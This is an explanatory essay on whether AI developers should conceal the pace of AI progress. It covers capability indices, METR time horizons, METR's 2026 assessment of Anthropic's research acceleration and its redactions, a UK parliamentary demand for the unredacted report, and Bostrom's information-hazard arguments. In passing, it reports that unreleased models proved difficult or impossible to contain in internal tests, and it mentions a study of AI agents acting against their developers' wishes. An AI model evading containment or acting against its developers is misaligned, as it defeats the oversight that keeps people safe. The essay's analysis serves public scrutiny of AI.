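# Whether to Conceal the Pace of AI Progress from the Public

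## What the pace of AI progress is, and what counts as concealing it

The pace of AI progress is how fast the abilities of the best AI systems are rising. The companies that build those systems, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, learn the pace first because they work with each new model before selling it. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what outsiders know about the technology and its risks comes from these companies. Whether companies or governments should conceal the pace from the public was a fairly abstract question until 2026, when it became a practical one as AI took on more of the research that produces better AI.

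People who favour secrecy mainly worry that news of fast progress, or the details behind it, would help or provoke competitors. People who favour disclosure answer that nobody can prepare for, regulate or agree to a change they do not know is happening. The strength of either argument depends a good deal on what someone is hiding.

### Level, pace and acceleration

The level is how capable the best systems are at a given moment. "The best model can do a programming job that takes a skilled person four hours" describes a level. Adding "Four months ago, the best model could do only a two-hour job" shows the pace. If the next doubling takes two months, progress has accelerated.

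A company can be open about how capable its AI systems are without revealing how fast they are improving. One demonstration establishes that a system can do something, but an outsider needs at least two dated measurements on the same scale to calculate a rate of progress, and at least three to detect acceleration.

### How researchers measure the pace

The obvious way to measure the pace of AI progress is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score. But a benchmark can't separate models well when they all score near zero or all score near 100%, and models now move through the range between quickly. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into one capability index covering around 200 models. It gives each model a number for ability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how steeply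 scores rise with ability. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is the steepness, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on one scale, and the pace of progress is the slope of the highest θ over time.

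Ho and colleagues also tested how soon such an index would reveal a sudden acceleration. Using simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. However, they assumed that the pace changed on a single date, and real acceleration may be gradual. An index also has the same faults as its benchmarks, since developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests without improving it much elsewhere.

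Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, with "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on which tasks are measured.

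A time horizon expresses the same progress more tangibly, as the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task several times, fits a curve relating success to human completion time, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than those of an experienced employee.

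METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in mid-2026. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Models did far worse on work that required judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

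Companies' internal figures can also lower the estimate of how fast AI is progressing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google had published for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the popular charts greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. A developer might therefore conceal disappointing progress as well as rapid progress.

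The remaining approach is to measure a cause of the pace, AI research acceleration, which is the speed-up in AI development that comes from using AI to do the research. It is measured separately because better models could speed up the research that produces still better models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a model-training script run faster, with eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the trial compared two models on one task, it cannot show the total benefit of using AI, let alone the effect on an AI company's overall progress.

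Those last two quantities are easy to confuse, but they differ by a lot. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how they are related. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the training methods use it. Suppose each has been contributing one unit of growth a year. If overall progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still adds one, efficiency must add three, triple its earlier contribution. Allowing for other plausible starting shares and some doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra puts the increase at two to three times. Finding efficiency gains takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, in the sense that output is proportional to the square root of each, labour must rise by the square of the improvement,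 which is four to nine times.

Cotra then adjusts the estimate slightly, to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model is deliberately simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But it means that "AI has made our researchers ten times faster" and "AI has doubled our rate of progress" could both be true of one company in the same month. A developer could then choose which true figure to report, depending on whether it wants to sound calm or impressive.

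*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to how much research work AI has taken over. It proposes 14 metrics that would help track it, including how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to capital. Outsiders can estimate a few of these from public sources, such as the number of researchers, but AI companies would have to supply the figures for most of them.

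### What a delay hides

If a developer publishes everything d days late and the time horizon doubles every D days, the delay hides a rise by a factor of 2^(d/D). With a doubling time of 105 days, a 180-day delay hides a 3.3-fold rise. If the doubling time is halved, the same delay hides a rise of about 11 times.

| Doubling time | Rise hidden by a 90-day delay | Rise hidden by a 180-day delay |
|---|---|---|
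| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 105 days | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 52.5 days | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |

These figures are illustrative. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data, and warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Newsroom America's November account of METR's work gives four months. The 105-day doubling time is a little shorter than that, and the last row is a hypothetical in which the pace doubles again.

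The pace matters more than the table shows. A delay in publishing the latest horizon does little harm if people know the doubling time, because they can correct for the delay themselves. If the last published horizon was ten hours and the public knows that horizons double every 105 days, anyone can work out that the true figure after 180 days is probably near 33 hours. But if the doubling time has meanwhile halved and nobody has told them, they will still guess 33 hours when the true figure is about 108.

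Public charts have a related weakness, since METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public. The internal-external gap is the lag between a developer's best unreleased model and its best public one. A constant gap delays the public curve without changing its slope, but if the gap widens from three months to six over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, and the pace looks a quarter slower than it is. Advocates of disclosure expect the gap to grow.

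### Forms of concealment

Concealment here means deliberately keeping the public from an accurate view of the pace. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases for lack of staff time, but these delays and gaps are not concealment because they aren't meant to keep the public uninformed. A company that has never measured its own acceleration isn't concealing it either, though avoiding measurement in order to have nothing to report comes close.

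A developer may hide the level its systems have reached, the rate at which they are improving, the methods behind the improvement, or the evidence for any of these. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that scored well above the earlier trend, illustrates the difference. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as crediting the identifiable gains to human research and saying it could not substantiate this publicly because the details were "research-sensitive". The public had the result and Anthropic's explanation, but not the methods or the evidence. Keeping methods secret is ordinary commercial practice and need not distort anyone's view of the pace. But the explanation mattered in this case because gains from AI assistance could compound, while gains from human ingenuity may be a one-off, and outsiders had to take the company's word for which these were.

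The means of concealment also vary. Silence about a model's existence creates a deep secret, one that people don't know to ask about. Redaction, the removal of specific information before publication, usually creates a shallow secret, because readers can see that something is missing. For example, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was able to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

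Understatement is harder to spot than an outright falsehood, such as announcing a plateau while internal scores climbed. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that exceeding that factor seemed plausible. Both versions could be sincere, but someone who read only the public one would think the company was more certain than it was.

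Governments, unlike companies, can classify information, which makes disclosing it a crime and can bind a company that would rather speak. Governments may also receive information that is kept from the public, since secrets are rarely kept from everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report some sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Regulators would then know the pace of progress, but voters, and perhaps most legislators, would not. Hiding information from rivals alone is much harder, because competitors can read whatever a company publishes for citizens.

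Withholding a model is also different from withholding the news that it exists. *USA* (2026), a written question and answer in the UK Parliament, records the Conservative MP David Reed asking whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister, Chris Elmore, answered on 3 December that the government's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment, but he neither confirmed nor denied the pause. Even so, Reed was able to ask about it, and people who know that a company is holding back a model can demand to know why, how strong it is and who has tested it.

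### Unreleased models in December 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also said the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. According to the report, staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

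An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited delays to the training of a recent model to allow for more security.

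The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not quantify "far more powerful" in months or index points. There is public evidence that the unreleased models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and another helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems. But these results are almost no evidence of how fast the models are improving.

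If the companies keep their best models internal, METR's public chart will stop tracking the frontier, even if the companies are acting for safety reasons and don't mean to mislead anyone. Outsiders will then depend on whatever measurements the companies choose to publish or let someone else make.

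## The METR assessment of Anthropic and the evidence left out of it

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let an outside group, METR, measure how fast it was improving its models. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. On 12 September, a month into the work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the share sale was planned for later that month. Anthropic therefore had commercial and political reasons to care what number METR arrived at.

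### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews and a review of data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

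METR got much more access than outsiders normally do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and on reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks). METR also saw how much computing power went to each area, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

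Some of the most valuable data METR got for measuring the pace of progress were the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let METR put models that the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. Brinsa points out that on the date employees get access, an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders still think the previous generation is the newest.

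Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The benchmark scores for those models therefore come from Anthropic, and METR did not rerun the tests. It could question the researchers who produced the scores and compare the scores with other internal data, which gives some protection against error.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

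### How much faster the models were improving

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It includes some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index.

To estimate how much progress has sped up, METR plots each model's score against its date and divides the slope of the trend after October 2025 by the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph several ways and gives the later slope as about 29 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old rate.

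METR also tried other ways of doing the calculation, which Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both describe:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main index analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | about 2 times |

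The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The second row comes largely from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The pace would have barely increased at 1.1 and nearly tripled at 2.9.

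METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so the comparison understates its recent gains. The public data aren't enough to show which is right.

The overall judgement of "about twice" draws on evidence besides the index. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what a good answer is and grade answers against that. Some of the team disagreed with the judgement, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

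#### A jump or a lasting change

A single very good model can make a trend look steeper even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. Anthropic's estimates from April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, depended heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. The slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, produced a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, because the second line then rested on only two months of progress.

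Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. But METR also had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these stayed too far above the old trend to fit that explanation. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

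But in one of dprkay's versions of the graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Forecasts depend on how much of the change was a jump, which raises the level once, and how much was a steeper slope, which keeps raising it. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with public data and could not determine a precise rate because several curves fitted well.

#### How much of it was due to AI

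METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

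nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that began that year, responded to METR's assessment with a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but a similar one appeared in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than its competitor. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 change, because they weren't good enough at the time.

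METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Its 80% figure describes October 2026. For both claims to hold, AI's contribution must have grown over the year while the other causes faded. That is possible, but nostalgebraist describes the slope since the break as roughly straight, so the two changes would have had to roughly cancel out. The detailed training metrics might show whether they did. Brinsa notes that outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations, although the answer matters for forecasts because gains from AI assistance could compound.

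### Why staff felt 12 times faster

In October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even accurate answers would not have measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In May, METR (2026) surveyed AI users, asking separately about the speed of their work and the value of what they produced, and warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. The distinction is important because someone can finish many more tasks with AI while the extra tasks are less useful.

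An employee may also be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast. The week's work now takes about 0.54 weeks (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

Speeding up individual researchers may not speed up a whole company by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power to run it. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's simple model, 12 times the labour with the same computing power would produce efficiency gains about 3.5 times as fast. If efficiency gains used to supply half of overall progress and growth in computing power the other half, overall progress would be (3.5 + 1)/2, or about 2.2 times as fast. The 12-fold figure and METR's estimate of about two are therefore less contradictory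 than they look.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, explains that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree.

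### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, but METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept private.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, defended them on X. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, though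 "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. It said that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's approximate pace is public, since anyone can read that METR thinks it has doubled, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for that claim. According to Mowshowitz, the withheld evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that could stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR reported seeing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the public cannot examine its reasons. This gap matters more than having to trust METR about the past year. Other evidence may eventually confirm or correct the estimate for 2026, but a government deciding what to do in 2027 needs to know now whether the pace is likely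 to rise again.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the missing pages contain anything alarming.

Selective redaction could also distort the evidence that remains. If the removed material pointed mostly towards faster progress, for example, even a careful reader of the public version would underestimate the pace. METR's overall judgement is less vulnerable to this distortion because METR formed it after seeing everything Anthropic provided. That judgement may therefore be more reliable than the published evidence for it, which makes it hard for readers to check.

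An earlier METR project shows that a company can allow close inspection without removing so much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. With a few exceptions noted in the report, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. But that report covered a different subject. Evidence that an AI agent might misbehave is embarrassing, but competitors can't learn much from it about how to train a better one. They might learn that from evidence about what has made research faster.

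People learned a lot from the assessment, even in its reduced form. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are among the best-informed people outside the companies, but without inside access they had put the pace well below METR's eventual estimate.

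### The August risk report and its private version

Anthropic had made its own statement about the pace on 14 August, two days after METR started work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page document covering February to July. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", though with noticeably less conviction, and disclosed that its models had saturated its best task-based tests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems. In the same risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2".

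The private version that METR read included an estimate as well as the sentence admitting that the true figure might exceed two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central figure was just under two, and that the company considered it more likely to be too high than too low. METR used the private data to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

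The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs. Cotra thought, from the public evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that week only that it "may imminently meet" it.

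METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

Someone who considers this concealment can point out that the missing sentence contained no training method or result that a competitor could copy, so Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's assessment doesn't obviously apply. Leaving the sentence out made the public version more reassuring on the one point that could trigger the company's own policy. The company was also preparing to sell shares. The public learned only 83 days later, from METR, that Anthropic had been less certain than it sounded.

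Anthropic also had reason to be careful with this subject because METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding part of the February risk report in May and found its evidence inadequate, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By August, it was clear that a careful reader would want to know about partial acceleration.

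There is a more innocent explanation. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair summary if your best estimate is just under two and you think it is more likely too high than too low. The 1.97 came from a single indicator, and METR calculated it afterwards. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have been trying to keep the difference between the two versions secret, since it gave METR the private one knowing that METR would publish a review, and then allowed METR to make the difference public.

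Anthropic and METR may have been measuring different things. As Benzinga reported it, Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. Suppose the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making the company 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. On METR's central figures, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been true in October.

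This defence justifies leaving out the exact number, but not the uncertainty about it. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two and told METR so, but did not tell the public. "Probably a little under two, but possibly over" would have been just as safe commercially and much more informative. Whether this counts as concealment depends on why someone left the sentence out, and comparing the two versions can't establish that. Someone may have wanted to reassure people, or an editor may have been shortening a long document and not noticed that the qualification mattered.

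### The request from the House of Commons

Three weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which was already looking into AI security, asked for the evidence left out of it. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions for an October session, including whether AI companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing.

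On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete assessment by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction.

Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full text or the missing passages. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on the day of the deadline that the redactions covered confidential, highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all of the redactions and did not address them individually.

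White wrote in the letter that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and described this as "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White then cited Amodei's call for a slower pace and his new essay proposing a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep humans involved in AI development.

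Those proposals make the refusal harder to defend. A legislature can't set a sensible speed limit without knowing how fast companies are going and what is driving them, and Anthropic was withholding some of the best evidence on both from legislators. But someone can consistently decline to hand documents to a committee of MPs today while supporting a future law that would require companies to give such evidence to a specialist regulator.

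Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee that has to scrutinise the risks. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

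Byrne's distinction exposes a gap in Anthropic's stated argument. White warned that other developers would learn how to go faster, but that would happen only if the information reached them, and members of the committee don't build AI models. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, or about having to give the same documents to every legislature that asked, but White raised neither point. Letting a few members read the material without keeping copies might address much of the worry about leaks.

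Byrne asked for the confidential copy by Friday 11 December. On 5 December, Anthropic still had six days to answer.

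## The case for keeping the pace from the public

Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Other possible reasons to keep the pace of AI progress secret are that hostile states might respond with theft or force, the public or the markets might react badly, and early estimates might be wrong.

Some of these reasons have open defenders, while others are motives that critics attribute to AI companies. The critics may be wrong about a company's motive, and even a real motive may not justify secrecy. For example, a company that hides how fast it is progressing to avoid regulation couldn't offer that reason to the people the regulation would protect.

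Most of the arguments are also stronger for hiding methods than for hiding the pace.

### What rivals could learn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He lists several dozen types without trying to weigh them against the benefits of information, and he says the best response is often to act as if the hazard did not exist. The first two columns of the table below follow his definitions, and the last two apply them to AI development.

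| Hazard | Source of the harm | If a company reveals its methods | If a company reveals its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as a blueprint | Rivals can copy a training recipe | Rivals get no recipe |
| Idea | A general idea, or proof that something is possible | Skilled rivals can work out the details | Rivals learn that much faster progress is possible |
| Attention | A pointer to one option among many | Rivals learn which known technique matters | Rivals learn that the field deserves more money |
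| Competitiveness | A competitor's gain in knowledge | Rivals save time and experiments | Rivals can plan around the leader's schedule |
| Enemy | An enemy's gain in knowledge | A hostile state can build a similar system | A hostile state learns how long it has to respond |
| Embarrassment | Damage to someone's reputation | Little | Those who are visibly behind may spend heavily to catch up |
| Recognition | Public acknowledgement of something people had privately known | Little | Officials can no longer act as if nothing has changed |

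The idea hazard is the best reason to think that the pace alone could help a rival. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. Suppose a rival has eight research directions to try, each takes a month, and exactly one works. If the rival is told which one, it needs one month. If it knows only that one of them works, it needs four and a half months on average. If it doesn't know that any of them works, it may give up after three. News of fast progress can therefore help a rival, though much less than learning the method would.

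This kind of news also loses most of its value once it is published. Every AI developer now knows that METR thinks Anthropic's pace has doubled, so repeating the estimate next year won't reveal again that such a pace is possible. Bostrom would add that repetition can still do harm by keeping attention on the idea.

How much a rival can learn from a figure depends on how detailed it is. A rival that reads "twice as fast as last year" learns almost nothing about the cause. Monthly scores for each subject, with the date of every internal model, might let it connect a jump in programming ability with a rumoured new training method. Anthropic seems to have made roughly this distinction, since METR could still publish its main conclusions. Even a company worried about helping its rivals was therefore willing to let the approximate pace become public.

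Rivals could also respond to the news by raising more money. Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response to the United States' embarrassment over the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Seeing that they were behind was enough to make the Americans start spending, even without Soviet blueprints. Similarly, investors and governments might put more money into AI if they learned that one company was pulling ahead.

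Critics suspect companies of a related motive. If the winner of the race will take most of the rewards, a leader may want to hide how fast it is moving so that its competitors don't try harder. This is a guess about what companies want, and those that need to raise billions of dollars also benefit from looking fast. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicised mathematical proofs that their unreleased models helped to produce, which probably spurred competitors more than a published growth rate would have. A company that advertises its most impressive results can't easily justify hiding its pace on the grounds that revealing it would provoke competitors.

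#### Bostrom's argument about openness

The fullest argument that openness could make an AI race more dangerous is from 2017. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, mostly uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. His argument has four steps:

1. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data.
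2. More developers can then build systems close to the best in the world.
3. The leader can no longer pause, or accept a safer but slower system, without losing the lead.
4. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes another six months after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could wait, but one with a month's lead would have to choose between safety and staying ahead.

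Publishing the pace doesn't start this sequence, because a rival that learns how fast Anthropic is improving its models still doesn't have Anthropic's algorithms. The first step doesn't happen, and the leader keeps its advantage. The third and fourth steps could still happen if the news led rivals to spend more or take less care. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note citing a simple formal model in which transparency about capabilities makes the race worse on average, even when it reveals nothing useful for designing AI.

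In the main text, Bostrom treats openness about capabilities separately. He defines it as openness about what AI can do at a given time and how soon people expect further advances, so it covers both the level and the pace. He expects it to help people prepare and to direct more work towards the risks when that work is most needed, and he notes that neither benefit requires publishing technical details. He calls the overall effect mixed because this openness might affect the race, but he tentatively thinks that giving many people more foresight would be good for politics. Someone who relies on his argument for keeping algorithms secret therefore needs a further argument for keeping the pace secret.

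A defender of secrecy could draw an argument from what Bostrom writes about timing. He thinks openness about science and code does less harm while advanced AI is far off, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. Near the end of the race to build it, a secret might keep the leader ahead for the few months that count. If AI is already speeding up its own development, late 2026 may be close to that stage. That is a good reason to guard methods more carefully than in 2017, but warnings also become more urgent when people have less time to act on them.

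### Hostile states

The threat from hostile states is the argument for secrecy that applies most directly to the pace. A government that is a year behind and expects the gap to stay the same can wait. If it learns that the leader is accelerating and may soon be impossible to catch, it has a reason to act while it still can, by stealing a model, sabotaging a data centre or even using military force. Theft would be especially tempting if the model could do AI research, because the thief could use it to close the rest of the gap.

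This is a version of what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard. He also suggests that uncertainty can be useful between hostile powers, and that the United States and the Soviet Union may have kept their strategic positions somewhat ambiguous for this reason. A government could similarly want other countries to be unsure how large its AI lead is or how fast that lead is growing.

But Bostrom also imagines a country that is far ahead in military research, but whose secrets leak enough to keep its enemy within about one generation of weapons. If the country invents new generations faster, they leak faster, so both sides end up with more destructive weapons and the gap stays the same. Bostrom concludes that such a country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. For AI, this reasoning supports slowing down at least as much as it supports secrecy.

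The most direct objection is that secrecy may not work against the hostile governments it is aimed at. Foreign intelligence services can watch data centres, recruit employees and break into computer systems, while ordinary citizens can't. If a hostile government finds out the pace anyway, secrecy has hidden it only from citizens whose own government or companies are concealing it.

Secrecy can also make a hostile state more suspicious. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable and search harder for it. A government that can't see how fast its rival is moving may also plan for the worst case, when a modest published figure might have alarmed it less.

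Hiding the growth rate also doesn't make a model harder to steal. Better computer security does, and a company can improve it while publishing its pace. Secrecy makes more sense for a specific forecast, such as the month when a company expects to finish a model that can break into military networks. That forecast would give an attacker a deadline, while an estimate of how much progress sped up over the past year would give them much less to act on.

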